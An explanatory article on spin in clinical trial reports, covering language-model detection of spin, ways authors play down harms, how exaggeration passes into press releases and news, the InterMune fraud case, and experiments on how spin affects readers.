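Perlis (2025), in *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 Turbo a definition of spin and a list of its types. He first tested it on 60 abstracts from an earlier study of cancer trials, already labelled for spin, and ran each one four times. The model caught every abstract with spin and wrongly flagged 9% of those without it. He then applied it to abstracts published from 2013 to 2023 in three leading psychiatric journals. It flagged possible or probable spin in 230 of 529 abstracts of randomised trials (43.5%), a sample that included successful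 trials. If the model also wrongly flagged 9% of the psychiatric abstracts without spin, which Perlis did not check, the true figure would be about 38%. The odds of spin fell by about 8% a year over the period.

Windisch (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, looked for spin less directly, without requiring the model to recognise it. The model classifies whether a trial met its primary endpoint, first from the abstract's conclusion alone and then from the title and full abstract. If its answer is "yes" from the conclusion but, correctly, "no" from the full abstract, the conclusion is probably misleading.

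Windisch tested whether three OpenAI models could tell from the abstracts of 250 cancer trials whether each trial had met its primary endpoint. The trials came from seven major journals, and each had two groups and one primary endpoint. Two people had independently classified them, with 97.2% agreement, and 104 had missed the endpoint. The best model, o1, classified 92% of the trials correctly from the conclusion alone and 97% from the title and abstract. It misclassified ten failed trials as successful when given only the conclusion, but got them right when given the title and abstract. Six of the ten conclusions left out the primary endpoint, one cited an improvement in a subgroup, and one mixed primary and secondary endpoints without distinguishing them. The other two were false alarms, because the conclusions correctly named the better treatment but o1 did not identify it as the control.

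This method found probable spin in 8 of 104 failed trials (8%), far below the share that human raters usually find. It detects spin only when a conclusion is misleading enough to change a yes-or-no answer, so it will normally miss a conclusion in which the author admits that the trial failed and then writes of an "encouraging trend". Windisch also looked at ten randomly chosen failed trials that the model had classified correctly from the conclusion, and one of those conclusions reported the primary endpoint only for a subgroup that had improved. The method may therefore miss a fair number of cases, though ten trials are too few to estimate how many. It is better for flagging conclusions for an editor to reread than for measuring how common spin is, especially since other research has found that spin misleads language models more easily than it misleads people.

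To detect outcome switching, a program has to compare a trial's planned outcome with the reported one, and the wording often differs even when the outcome hasn't changed. "Glycaemic control" is an acceptable match for a blood-sugar measure called HbA1c, but "systolic BP" covers only part of "blood pressure". Ajdovec and colleagues tested small, openly available language models on 2,496 such pairs of outcomes. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of claimed matches that are correct with the share of true matches that the model finds. A perfect score is 1.

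A majority vote of three models scored 0.78. The vote was right on 90% of the pairs, but a program that always answered "different" would have been right on 79%. Earlier researchers had scored between 0.87 and 0.90 with versions of BERT, an older and smaller kind of language model, which they had trained on labelled pairs. Their dataset contained duplicates that Ajdovec and colleagues removed, so the scores are not strictly comparable. The newer small models did not need that training and could also explain their answers. More than half of the explanations were useful, but about one in ten contained invented information. Ajdovec and colleagues also gave the models outcomes already extracted from the papers, so a working detector would still have to find the planned and reported outcomes by itself.

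## How are harms played down?

Most studies that count spin look at how benefits are reported, but authors can also play down a treatment's harms, usually by leaving things out. An adverse event is any unwelcome medical event during a trial, whether or not the treatment caused it. It is serious if it kills the patient, threatens their life, puts them in hospital or causes lasting disability. Cancer researchers also grade events by severity, from 1 (mild) through 3 (severe) and 4 (life-threatening) to 5 (fatal).

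Suppose that in the invented heart failure trial, 9 of the 200 patients on the drug had serious bleeding, against 4 of the 200 on placebo. Another 31 patients on the drug and 36 on placebo had nothing worse than bruises. An author could write:

> The drug was well tolerated, with no significant difference in bleeding events.

### Omission, pooling and cut-offs

The simplest technique is to leave harms out of the abstract, as nine in ten of the robotic physiotherapy abstracts did. Tier and colleagues cite a similar figure, 93.5%, for physiotherapy trials in low back pain. Their own two raters agreed on this item in 95.6% of trials, more often than on any other, which makes it one of the firmer results in their study. They suspect that many of the unreported events were minor, such as skin irritation, but a reader who sees no mention of harms can't tell whether there were none, whether they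 were trivial or whether anyone looked. *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty* reports that only 10 of 58 trials of cosmetic nose surgery adequately summarised both benefits and harms in the abstract.

*Bias in reporting of end points of efficacy and toxicity* (2013), by Vera-Badillo and colleagues, covers 164 randomised trials of breast cancer treatments published from 1995 to 2011. They judged the reporting of toxicity, or harm from treatment, to be biased in 67% of the trials. Only 32% of the articles gave the frequency of grade 3 and 4 events in the abstract.

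Toxicity was under-reported more often when the treatment had met its primary endpoint, though the evidence for this association is modest (p = 0.044, according to Healio's *Spin and bias common in breast cancer studies*, 2013). Spin about benefit, by contrast, is concentrated in failed trials. Vera-Badillo suggested that investigators or sponsors with a good result may prefer to focus on it and play down the toxicity.

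Grouping serious events with trivial ones can hide the serious ones. If the investigators in the heart failure trial count serious bleeding and bruises together, 40 patients in each group had a "bleeding event", and the drug looks no worse than placebo. Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues (2023) warn against this use of grouping in *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration*, a guideline that extends the CONSORT checklist. Grouping can also be helpful, because related events may together reveal a syndrome that is hard to see in any one of them. Junqueira and colleagues therefore ask trial authors to explain how they grouped events and whether they had planned the grouping in advance.

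Cancer trial reports often group adverse events of different severity together. AHDB's *Adverse events reporting in oncology studies suboptimal*, a trade-press article, describes a review of publications covering 96,125 patients. In that review, 88% of the publications grouped events of varying severity. *Adverse events reporting in phase 3 oncology clinical trials of checkpoint inhibitors* covers 46 trials of drugs that help the immune system attack tumors. Of those trials, 74% did not report grade 3 events separately from grade 4.

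Authors can also list only events above some frequency. In the heart failure trial, a table of "adverse events in at least 5% of patients" would omit serious bleeding, because the rates were 4.5% and 2%. With 200 patients in each group, that cut-off can leave out up to nine cases of any harm per group, however serious. In the review that AHDB describes, 96% of publications reported only events above a threshold of frequency or severity, and 37% did not specify their criteria. Only 35% of the checkpoint inhibitor trials reported events that affected fewer than 10% of patients.

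A table that lists only harms of grade 3 and above can leave out lower-grade harms that seriously affect patients. Ethan Ludmir, a cancer specialist, points out in Healio's *Toxicity in phase 3 cancer trials often unreported, minimized* (2025) that a patient may recover from a grade 3 bleed, while daily grade 2 nausea and fatigue can badly damage quality of life.

Some harms are never counted. In a run-in period, investigators may give patients the drug before the trial proper begins and exclude those who react badly, so the patients who remain tolerate the drug better than new patients would. Junqueira and colleagues cite a review of 470 trials published in 2014. Twenty-five of those trials had some kind of run-in period, and most of their reports described it incompletely.

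### "Well tolerated", "manageable", "acceptable"

An author who calls a drug "well tolerated" judges its harms without describing them. In a 2018 *BMJ* article, which Janet Fricker describes for the cancer education organisation ecancer, Gyawali and colleagues examined reports of 122 randomised trials of cancer drugs, published in 2016 in five leading journals. Fifty-three of the reports (43%) used "tolerable", "acceptable", "manageable", "feasible", "safe" or a related form. Of those 53, 14 had no data on severe events and 22 had none on serious events. One report described most patients as having an "acceptable adverse-event profile" on ribociclib, a breast cancer drug, although more than twice as many patients had severe events on the drug as in the control group.

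Most of the 53 reports did include data on severe events, so a softening word does not prove that the authors concealed anything. Gyawali and colleagues object to such words even when the report includes the data, because patients differ in how much harm they find acceptable and should decide for themselves. They propose asking the trial's patients and reporting the percentage who found the harms tolerable.

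Miller, Passy and Sherry (2025), in *Incomplete Toxicity Reporting and Use of Toxicity-Minimizing Language*, examined a much larger sample of 407 late-phase cancer trials published from 2002 to 2020 and found minimizing language in 46%. Only 32% reported all four measures the researchers checked for: total adverse events, total serious events, deaths, and how many patients stopped treatment because of toxicity. According to Oncology Nursing News' *Toxicity May Be Underreported in Phase 3 Oncology Trials*, the most common minimizing term was "tolerable", and such terms appeared in 44% of discussion sections but only 19% of abstracts.

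The highest count comes from *Adverse Event Reporting in Randomized Clinical Trials for Multiple Myeloma*, in which Najjar, McCarron and colleagues (2023) found at least one minimizing term in 56 of 65 trials (86%). They searched all journals rather than only leading ones, and used a longer list of words than Gyawali and colleagues did. The list included "expected" and "convenient", though they concede that "convenient" may reasonably describe how patients take a drug.

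Najjar and colleagues found no sign that trial authors used minimizing terms more often for milder drugs, as we would expect if the terms were useful shorthand from doctors who know what patients can bear. For each 10-point rise in the percentage of patients with grade 3 or 4 events, the odds of a minimizing term were 1.35 times as high, with a confidence interval of 0.88 to 2.10. Najjar and colleagues conclude that the terms did not reflect the actual rates. That is a strong conclusion from a nonsignificant result, since only six of the trials in this comparison lacked such a term. Trial authors may even have used the terms more often for harsher drugs. If they used them less often, the interval suggests that the odds fell by no more than 12% per 10 points, so "tolerable" is at best a weak sign that a drug is mild.

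Drug companies don't seem to be the only ones who use words that play down harms. Najjar and colleagues found such words in 95% of industry-sponsored trials and 75% of others, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio was wide, from 1.05 to 41. Miller and colleagues studied about six times as many trials and found no association between the words and the sponsor. In that sample, 37% of industry-sponsored trials reported toxicity completely, compared with 4% of those run by cooperative groups, which are networks of research centers.

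### What "no significant difference in harms" leaves open

Even without counting the bruises, the heart failure abstract could report "no significant difference" in serious bleeding, because the p-value is about 0.16. This is weak evidence of safety, since investigators usually recruit enough patients to detect a benefit. If the drug doubled serious bleeding from 2% to 4%, a trial with 200 patients per group would find a significant difference only about one time in five. For an 80% chance, it would need about 1,140 patients per group, compared with about 460 to detect the difference in hospital admissions. Detecting a harm that doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 would take about 23,500 per group.

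The significance threshold is meant to limit mistaken claims of benefit. When authors apply it to harms, it makes it hard to warn readers about them, though a patient would probably prefer some false alarms to a missed danger.

When no patient has the event, a simple calculation gives the highest rate that the data still allow. Let *p* be the true chance that a patient on the drug has the event. Each patient escapes it with probability 1 − *p*, so if patients are independent, the chance that all *n* escape is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest plausible rate is the one at which a run of *n* escapes would happen only 5% of the time:

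(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3, or:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If none of 300 patients has liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/300, or 1 in 100. As a check, 0.99^300 is 0.049, so a trial of 300 patients would miss a 1-in-100 harm entirely about one time in twenty. It would miss a 1-in-200 harm more than one time in five. (The rule gives a one-sided 95% limit. The usual two-sided interval extends to about 3.7/*n*.)

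The rule holds only if the investigators would have noticed every case. Junqueira and colleagues describe a trial of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots but can trigger an immune reaction that causes them. The reaction appears 5 to 14 days after treatment starts, but the investigators checked for it only on days 1 to 5 after surgery. A count of zero from such a trial would be almost no evidence about the risk, however many patients took part.

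### What would support a claim of safety

Investigators can support a claim of safety by applying the non-inferiority test to harms. They set a margin in advance, and the confidence interval must lie entirely below it. Anyone who claims that an AI model adds no danger can use the same test.

Suppose the margin is one extra serious event per 100 patients, though the right margin depends on the harm and on how much the treatment helps. In the heart failure trial, serious bleeding was 2.5 percentage points more common on the drug, with a confidence interval from 1.0 point less to 6.0 points more. The difference is nonsignificant, but the trial fails the test because the drug might cause six extra serious bleeds per 100 patients, which is far above the margin.

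Junqueira and colleagues reproduce results from a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide, in which serious gastrointestinal events affected 92 of 4,717 patients on the drug and 87 of 4,715 on placebo. The difference is about 0.1 percentage points, with an interval from 0.5 points fewer to 0.6 points more. This difference is not statistically significant, but the whole interval lies below one extra event per 100 patients, so an author could fairly write that the trial ruled out an increase of that size.

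Pancreatitis, a dangerous inflammation of the pancreas, shows why the margin has to suit the event. In the same trial, 10 patients on albiglutide and 7 on placebo had it. The interval for the difference ends at 0.2 percentage points, so this result also passes easily. But fewer than 2 in 1,000 patients on placebo had pancreatitis, so a rise of one percentage point would have meant nearly eight times as many cases. The relative risk was 1.43, with an interval from 0.54 to 3.75, so the trial did not rule out a tripling. If the investigators had set the margin at a doubling of risk, pancreatitis would have failed, while serious gastrointestinal events, with a relative risk of at most 1.41, would still have passed. An author who chose the margin after seeing the result could often find one that it met.

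Poor monitoring makes the test easier to pass. If doctors miss half of the events in each group, the measured difference between the groups also halves. Patients who stop a drug because it harms them often have missing data, which can also make the groups look more alike than they are. Passing the test therefore supports a claim of safety only if the investigators looked for the harm properly and for long enough.

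### Short abstracts and rare events

The CONSORT guidance on harms, by Junqueira and colleagues, asks for the important harms in the abstract, a summary in the main report and complete data in supplementary material. It accepts that an abstract has room for only a few results and that counts of rare events are mostly noise, but it does not treat either as a reason to leave harms out. It strongly advises against using frequency or severity thresholds to select which harms to report. Authors who do use a selection rule should fix it in advance and state it.

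The guidance also discourages "safe", because readers may take it to mean that there are no harms. Patient representatives who helped develop the guidance thought even "side effect" downplays harm, so it recommends "harms" and "adverse events".

Numbers need little more space than adjectives. In one abstract that the guidance gives as an example, the authors reported serious adverse events in 16 of 958 women given intravenous iron and 13 of 976 given standard treatment. An honest account of bleeding in the heart failure trial would also be short:

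> Serious bleeding affected 9 of 200 patients on the drug and 4 of 200 on placebo (difference 2.5 percentage points; 95% confidence interval 1.0 fewer to 6.0 more). The trial was too small to rule out a substantial increase.

Noise in data on harms can exaggerate them as well as hide them. Patients who hear about a possible harm may be more likely to report it, which researchers call the nocebo effect. When investigators rely on patients to volunteer complaints, Junqueira and colleagues consider p-values of little relevance and advise caution even with estimates of the difference. For harms that investigators looked for systematically, they recommend confidence intervals, which show how noisy the result is. They also want authors to report zeros, so that other researchers can combine trials that are each too small to detect a rare harm.

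Authors have been slow to follow this advice. Junqueira and colleagues reviewed earlier assessments of how well 522 trials followed the previous version of the guidance, published in 2004. The share of trials that met each item ranged from 9% to 69%, and reporting had improved only slightly since 2004.

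## Does spin carry over into press releases, news and lay summaries?

Spin in a trial's abstract usually carries over into the press release and from there into the news. Most spin in news about trials therefore seems to start with researchers and press offices rather than journalists. Hardly anyone has rated lay summaries for spin.

### From abstract to news story

The slanted conclusion of the invented heart failure trial included the phrase "a strong trend toward significance". *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) examined how far such claims carry over into press releases and news. The researchers selected 70 press releases from a four-month period on EurekAlert, a free online database of science press releases. Each release was about a published randomised trial with two groups, and the researchers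 compared it with the conclusion of the trial's abstract. For the 41 trials that reached the news, they also examined the story that gave the trial the most words.

Spin appeared in 28 of the 70 abstract conclusions (40%) and 33 of the press releases (47%). Thirteen releases did not acknowledge a nonsignificant primary endpoint, 11 stressed before-and-after changes within a group, and 7 presented a nonsignificant difference as equivalence. Among the 41 trials with news coverage, the number with spin rose slightly at each step, from 17 abstracts to 19 releases to 21 news stories (51%).

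Of the 17 abstracts with spin, 16 had a press release and a news story with the same spin. Of the 24 abstracts without spin, only three had a press release that added some, and the news story repeated it in all three cases. Only two news stories had spin that the press release did not.

Spin in the abstract was the only factor that independently predicted spin in the release. Spin appeared in 93% of releases when the abstract had spin and in 17% when it had none, a risk ratio of 5.6 (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 11.0). Releases about small trials had spin more often than releases about large ones, but this association was not independent of spin in the abstract. The rate was almost the same whether or not a press officer wrote the release, and whether or not industry helped fund the trial. It was also about the same for trials that missed their primary endpoints (46%) as for the others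 (48%), although failure is the best predictor of spin in abstracts. But because only 24 trials failed, the data are compatible with a difference of about 25 percentage points in either direction.

Yavchitz and colleagues also had one pair of assessors judge from the full article whether patients should get the treatment, and another pair judge from the press release alone. The pair who read the articles considered the treatment beneficial in 38 of the 70 trials, while the pair who read the releases considered it beneficial in 55. Neutral verdicts fell from 18 to 2. Part of this shift could be because the second pair was more generous. But generosity alone would not explain why they overestimated the benefit when reading 16 of the 33 releases with spin and only 3 of the 37 without it.

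Most press releases gave readers little information that would help them correct a slanted claim. Only 14% mentioned the study's limitations and 20% gave safety figures, while 41% described the primary result without numbers.

These figures are somewhat uncertain. The average kappa for spin was 0.56, so the raters often had to settle disagreements. They also checked only the abstract's conclusion, so a release that seemed to add spin may have taken it from elsewhere in the article. Haneef and colleagues found a much higher rate in a different sample, which started from stories highlighted by Google's health news rather than from trials with press releases. Of those stories, 88% contained spin, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Spin happens* (2019).

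### Exaggeration in university press releases

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, examined a wider range of research. They collected 462 press releases issued by 20 leading UK universities in 2011 on health-related studies, along with the journal articles and 668 news stories. They counted a release or story as exaggerated if it made a stronger claim than the journal article did, without judging whether the article's own claims were justified.

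This measure is narrower than spin because it ignores any overstatement already in the article. It is also easier to apply, and the average kappa for agreement between coders was 0.88. For causal claims, the coders used a scale that ran from "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" through "might increase cancer risk" to "increases cancer risk". They counted a release as exaggerated if, for example, it used the last wording when the article used the first.

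They looked for exaggeration of three kinds, each in the releases where it could occur:

| Exaggeration | Releases that had it | News stories that had it when the release did | News stories that had it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to change behavior | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Claims about people from animal, cell or simulation studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

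The corresponding odds ratios are 6.5, 20 and 56, which make the differences look larger than the percentages do. The odds ratio for exaggerated causal claims is 20, for example, but such claims were about four and a half times as common in the news when the release had one. Still, if we apply these percentages to the number of stories in each group, about 70% to 86% of the exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated release.

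*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) again found that exaggeration in news was associated with exaggeration in press releases, using UK university releases from 2014 and 2015. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined releases from prominent journals. Exaggeration was less common in these releases, at 23% for advice and 21% for causal claims, according to *Causal interpretation of correlational studies*, an analysis of German medical news. It was still associated with exaggeration in news stories.

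This association alone cannot show that the release caused the exaggeration in the news. Some journal articles may be easy to exaggerate, so a press officer and a journalist could overstate them independently. Sumner and colleagues acknowledge this, but they cite other evidence that journalists rely on releases, including the quotes and study details in the news stories. The figures still make it hard to blame journalists for most of the exaggeration, because it was usually in the release before the story appeared.

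Exaggerated press releases did not get significantly more news coverage, although press officers might exaggerate because they expect it to attract journalists. Of the releases with exaggerated advice, 59% led to at least one story, against 52% of those without it. The gap was also about 7 percentage points for causal claims and for claims about people. All three confidence intervals include both zero and gains of more than 20 points, so these results don't show that exaggeration is ineffective. The releases were also about different studies. If press officers exaggerate most when a study is dull, exaggeration could raise coverage without any visible difference between the groups. Only an experiment that varied the wording could show whether it does, and the same research group later registered one.

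Caveats did not seem to deter journalists. Among press releases that made causal claims, 69% of those with a caveat received news coverage, compared with 51% of those without. But caveats were rare, and press officers may have added them mainly to releases they already expected to get coverage.

Sumner and colleagues assign most of the responsibility to scientists, because universities rarely issue a release without the researchers' approval. Press releases may be able to improve. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that the share of releases with causal overstatements fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after the original study appeared, though natural fluctuation could also explain the drop.

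### The InterMune case

At least one slanted press release has led to a criminal conviction. InterMune, an American biotechnology company, sold Actimmune (interferon gamma-1b), a drug the FDA had approved for two rare childhood diseases. The company also tested it as a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. The drug did not significantly improve the trial's primary endpoint, which was how long patients lived without their disease getting worse.

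On 28 August 2002, InterMune announced in a press release that Actimmune had improved survival in the trial and reduced deaths by 70% among patients with mild to moderate disease. The 70% figure came from a subgroup analysis that the company planned only after seeing the results. According to LexBlog (2013), the FDA had already told InterMune that the data were insufficient to support this use of the drug, and the company then distributed the release widely to prescribers and the press.

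InterMune tested the survival claim in a larger trial of patients with mild to moderate disease, with survival as the primary endpoint, and stopped the trial in 2007 because the drug was not helping patients live longer.

In March 2008, federal prosecutors charged W. Scott Harkonen, InterMune's chief executive when it issued the release, with wire fraud and a felony under the Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act (Department of Justice, *Former Intermune CEO W. Scott Harkonen Indicted for Wire Fraud*, 2008). In September 2009, after a seven-week trial in California, a jury convicted him of wire fraud over the release but acquitted him of misbranding the drug (Green and Associates, a law firm, 2009; Scrip, *US Supreme Court declines ex-InterMune CEO appeal*). The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $20,000 fine.

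Harkonen appealed, arguing that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered the release. The First Amendment does not protect fraudulent speech, so the appeal depended on the jury's finding of fraud, according to JD Supra, a legal publisher. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 2013, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December. President Donald Trump pardoned Harkonen in January 2021, but a Delaware judge later ruled that the pardon did not erase the conviction, Mealey's reports in *Presidential Pardon Doesn’t Erase Drug Exec Harkonen’s Wire Fraud Conviction*.

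Some scientists thought the prosecution set a dangerous precedent. The Scientist's *Criminal Hype* quotes Steven Goodman, a biostatistician at Stanford University, who said that if courts applied the same rule to scientists, "a sizable proportion of them might be in jail today". Published counts partly support him, since about half of the abstracts for failed trials contain spin, and emphasizing a favorable subgroup is one of the standard techniques. Experts also disagree about how much weight a subgroup result deserves, which makes it a hard question for a jury to decide well.

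But fraud requires an intent to deceive, whereas the usual definition of spin deliberately leaves out motive. Unlike Harkonen's company, most researchers who overstate a subgroup result have not been warned by a regulator and have no drug to sell on the strength of the claim. The rule used to convict Harkonen would therefore apply to far fewer scientists than Goodman suggested. His worry is still reasonable for company researchers, who may have to guess when an optimistic reading of real data becomes a crime.

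### Lay summaries

Sponsors of clinical trials in the European Union must write a lay summary of the results. EMA's *CTIS public portal* (2024), a guide from the EU's drug regulator, says they should generally submit it within a year of the trial's end, or within six months if children took part. The regulator normally publishes the summary as soon as it arrives. Citeline's *Care Needed With Plain Language Summaries Of EU Study Results*, written before the rule took effect, warned that there was no provision for checking the content before publication.

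A sponsor also has some choice over which results to include. EU guidance calls for the primary endpoint and for secondary endpoints that are "patient-relevant", but does not define that term. The sponsor of the heart failure trial could reasonably say that breathlessness matters to patients, and then give the breathlessness result (p = 0.03) as much space as the failed result on hospital admissions.

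No published study appears to have rated sponsors' lay summaries for spin, promotional tone or missing harms. *Plain language summaries* (Stoll, Kerwer and colleagues, 2022) reviews the research on such summaries, but the experiments it covers test how features of a summary affect its readers. King, Yelling and colleagues, writing for an association of medical affairs professionals, note that some drug companies worry that plain-language summaries could count as promotion. They distinguish the legally required trial summary, which follows a template, from the plain-language summary of a journal article, which comes in many formats and is meant for a wider audience. Journal article summaries probably leave more room for a favorable slant, but this is also untested.

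The closest measurements come from studies of Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, each with a plain-language summary. *Linguistic analysis of plain language summaries and corresponding scientific summaries* (Šuto, Marušić and Buljan, 2023) compared the plain-language and scientific summaries of 275 cancer reviews and found that the two differed in how conclusive they were in only 7 cases. *Conclusiveness, linguistic characteristics and readability of Cochrane plain language summaries* reports that 80% of 4,360 summaries had no conclusive message, which suggests that Cochrane's writers, if anything, tend to say too little.

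We can't assume that a drug company's summaries are as restrained as Cochrane's. Cochrane's reviewers assess a whole body of evidence and have no product to sell, while a sponsor is describing its own trial. The 7 mismatches also concern only how conclusive the summaries were. A lay summary could be as conclusive as its abstract and still leave out the harms. It could also repeat spin from the abstract, as language models sometimes do when they write lay summaries.

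### Infographics

Many journals now publish one-page infographics, often called visual abstracts, that summarise a trial in pictures and a few words. In *Do infographics ‘spin’ the findings of health and medical research?*, Muller, Ferreira and colleagues examined 119 trials from 40 leading journals, all with a nonsignificant result on at least one primary endpoint. They found spin in 33% of the infographics, compared with 26% of the abstracts and 26% of the full texts.

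One study concludes that spin is no more common in infographics than in abstracts. The data are too imprecise to support so firm a conclusion, since the odds ratio was 1.4 with a confidence interval of 0.8 to 2.4. If 26% of abstracts have spin, that interval corresponds to a rate of about 22% to 46% for infographics.

The overall figures also combine results and conclusions sections, which showed different patterns. In the results sections, the odds of spin were about twice as high in infographics as in abstracts (odds ratio 2.1; 95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.1). For instance, ten infographics focused on significant secondary endpoints, compared with six abstracts. There was no such difference in the conclusions, but 37 of the 119 infographics had no conclusion, and so had one fewer section where spin could appear.

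*A cross-sectional study assessing visual abstracts of randomized trials revealed inadequate reporting* (2024) also found similar rates in the two formats, but both were much higher. Among 101 trials with a nonsignificant primary endpoint, 57% of the visual abstracts and 55% of the written ones had spin. It is unclear why this study found spin in about twice as many written abstracts as Muller and colleagues did. Muller and colleagues suggest that their rates were low because they used highly ranked journals, but the later study also used leading journals in each field, so its raters may have been stricter. The comparison between formats within each study is more reliable than either study's overall rate, because the same people rated both formats.

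Omissions may be a bigger problem than slanted wording. Across all 253 trials in the 2024 study, only 30% of the visual abstracts adequately reported the result on the primary endpoint, and 35% showed any harms. Visual abstracts by editors at leading general medical journals were more complete and accurate than those from specialty journals or the trials' own authors. *Reporting characteristics of journal infographics* found that infographics also rarely mentioned a study's limitations and that none disclosed a conflict of interest, although more than half of the original articles had declared at least one.

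## Does spin change what readers conclude?

Spin usually makes readers think better of a treatment. In experiments, it has raised average ratings by less than one point out of ten among experienced trial researchers and about two points among patients reading the news. It made no detectable difference in one large experiment where the abstract also stated the primary result clearly. No experiment has tested whether spin changes what doctors prescribe. In the only direct test, spin influenced language models more than human experts, but developers have since replaced the models tested.

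### Trial researchers reading abstracts

In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), Boutron, Altman and colleagues describe SPIIN, which seems to be the first randomised experiment on whether spin changes what readers conclude. They recruited 300 clinicians who had run trials, written them up or reviewed grant applications. Each read one abstract about a cancer trial that had missed its primary endpoint. Half were randomly assigned to read the published abstract, which had spin in its conclusion, and half to read a version the researchers had rewritten without spin. None knew the hypothesis.

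Readers rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely). The average was 3.6 for abstracts with spin and 2.9 for those without, according to The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*. The difference was 0.71 points, with a confidence interval of 0.07 to 1.35.

That is about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average. If we picked one reader from each group at random, the one who had read spin would give the higher rating about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if spin had no effect. The true effect could be smaller. An experiment with 150 readers in each group has only slightly more than an even chance of detecting an effect of this size, and small experiments are more likely to reach significance when chance has exaggerated the effect.

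Readers of the spin versions also rated the trial as less rigorous (4.5 against 5.1), but they were more interested in reading the full article (5.1 against 4.3). Some of them may have noticed that something was wrong and still rated the treatment more highly. But the rewritten abstracts also reported the results more completely, which could have made the same trial look more rigorous. The two groups of readers did not differ significantly in whether they wanted another trial of the treatment, but the gap was 0.64 points (p = 0.061), so an effect is quite possible.

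*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later study that gave the same abstracts to language models, reproduces one of the pairs. The trial compared two treatments for advanced breast cancer in 400 patients. The disease progressed at an 8% lower rate on the new treatment, with an interval from 26% lower to 14% higher. The published abstract concluded that the new treatment was "at least as effective" as the other, and the rewritten one that it "was not more effective". The interval is too wide to support either conclusion, so the published abstract was too favorable to the new treatment and the rewritten one too unfavorable. If the other rewritten abstracts were also too unfavorable, the 0.71-point difference somewhat overstates the effect of spin on readers compared with a fair summary.

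### Why a Japanese trial found no effect

*Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians* (Shinohara, 2017) reports a larger experiment with 567 primary care physicians in Japan. Each physician read one of five abstracts of psychiatric trials, with a conclusion that was either overstated or rewritten to remove the overstatement. On average, physicians rated the benefit of the treatment 4.10 with the overstated conclusion and 4.18 with the rewritten one. The confidence interval for the effect of overstatement runs from 0.42 points lower to 0.28 points higher.

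A shortage of readers can't explain this result. Shinohara and colleagues aimed for a 90% chance of detecting an effect about as large as SPIIN's, measured in standard deviations, and the usual formula gives about 85% for their 567 readers. Chance is a possible but weak explanation, because the two experiments' estimates differ by 0.78 points, with an interval of roughly 0.05 to 1.5.

The difference in design is a more convincing explanation. SPIIN changed every section of the abstract, so readers of a spin version sometimes lacked the figures they needed to check its conclusion. In the Japanese experiment, only the conclusion differed. If an abstract left out the primary endpoint or its result, Shinohara and colleagues added it to both versions. More than 60% of the physicians said they relied mainly on the results section, and about 15% on the conclusion. They also rated the overstated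 conclusions less valid than the others (3.9 against 4.8), so many of them evidently saw the mismatch between the conclusions and the results.

The spin was also milder. One of the five "overstated" conclusions first reported strong evidence that the treatment did not relieve hot flushes and similar symptoms, then mentioned possible small gains in sleep and mood. Another stated that the treatment had not improved symptoms of depression. Few readers of either would think that the trial had succeeded.

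It is harder to say how much the choice of readers mattered. Family doctors might be easier to mislead than trial researchers, but the doctors who took part were unusually interested in research. Only 11% of the 7,040 doctors invited visited the website, and nearly two thirds of participants had attended a workshop on evidence-based medicine.

Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues (2019), in *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*, reanalysed the ratings to see which physicians had spotted the overstatement. Among physicians who read an overstated conclusion, 67% of those who had led a clinical study rated its validity below 5, compared with 49% of the rest. The odds of such a rating fell by about a third with each extra decade in practice. But physicians who had led studies were also more likely to give low ratings to conclusions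 that weren't overstated, so part of their apparent skill at spotting overstatement came from rating conclusions more harshly in general.

### Larger effects from heavier spin

Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022), in *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers’ interpretation*, tested spin on a near miss much like the one in the invented heart failure trial. Their 297 readers, 81% of them students, read about an invented trial of two drugs for back pain. One drug had an advantage of 1.31 points on a 24-point disability scale. The researchers varied whether that result had a p-value of 0.06 or 0.04, and whether the abstract had spin. Readers then said whether they agreed that this drug was better, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The median answers were:

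| Result | Without spin | With spin |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.06 | 1 | 6 |
| p = 0.04 | 7 | 7 |

At a p-value of 0.06, spin moved the typical reader from flat disagreement to fairly strong agreement. It had no visible effect at 0.04, perhaps because readers were already giving the highest score.

The left-hand column is just as worrying. Without any spin, changing the p-value from 0.06 to 0.04 moved the median from one end of the scale to the other, although the estimated advantage was the same. The abstract with the p-value of 0.06 repeated that there was no statistically significant difference, and at least three quarters of its readers chose 1. An estimate that favors a drug with that p-value doesn't justify so much confidence that the drug is no better. Readers of the version without spin also drew the wrong conclusion, so the effect of spin looks bigger than it was.

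The spin was also heavy. It included a favorable title, two subgroup results and phrases such as "much better", and Jankowski and colleagues could not tell which of these influenced readers. They used only one abstract, and about a quarter of the people they randomised did not finish.

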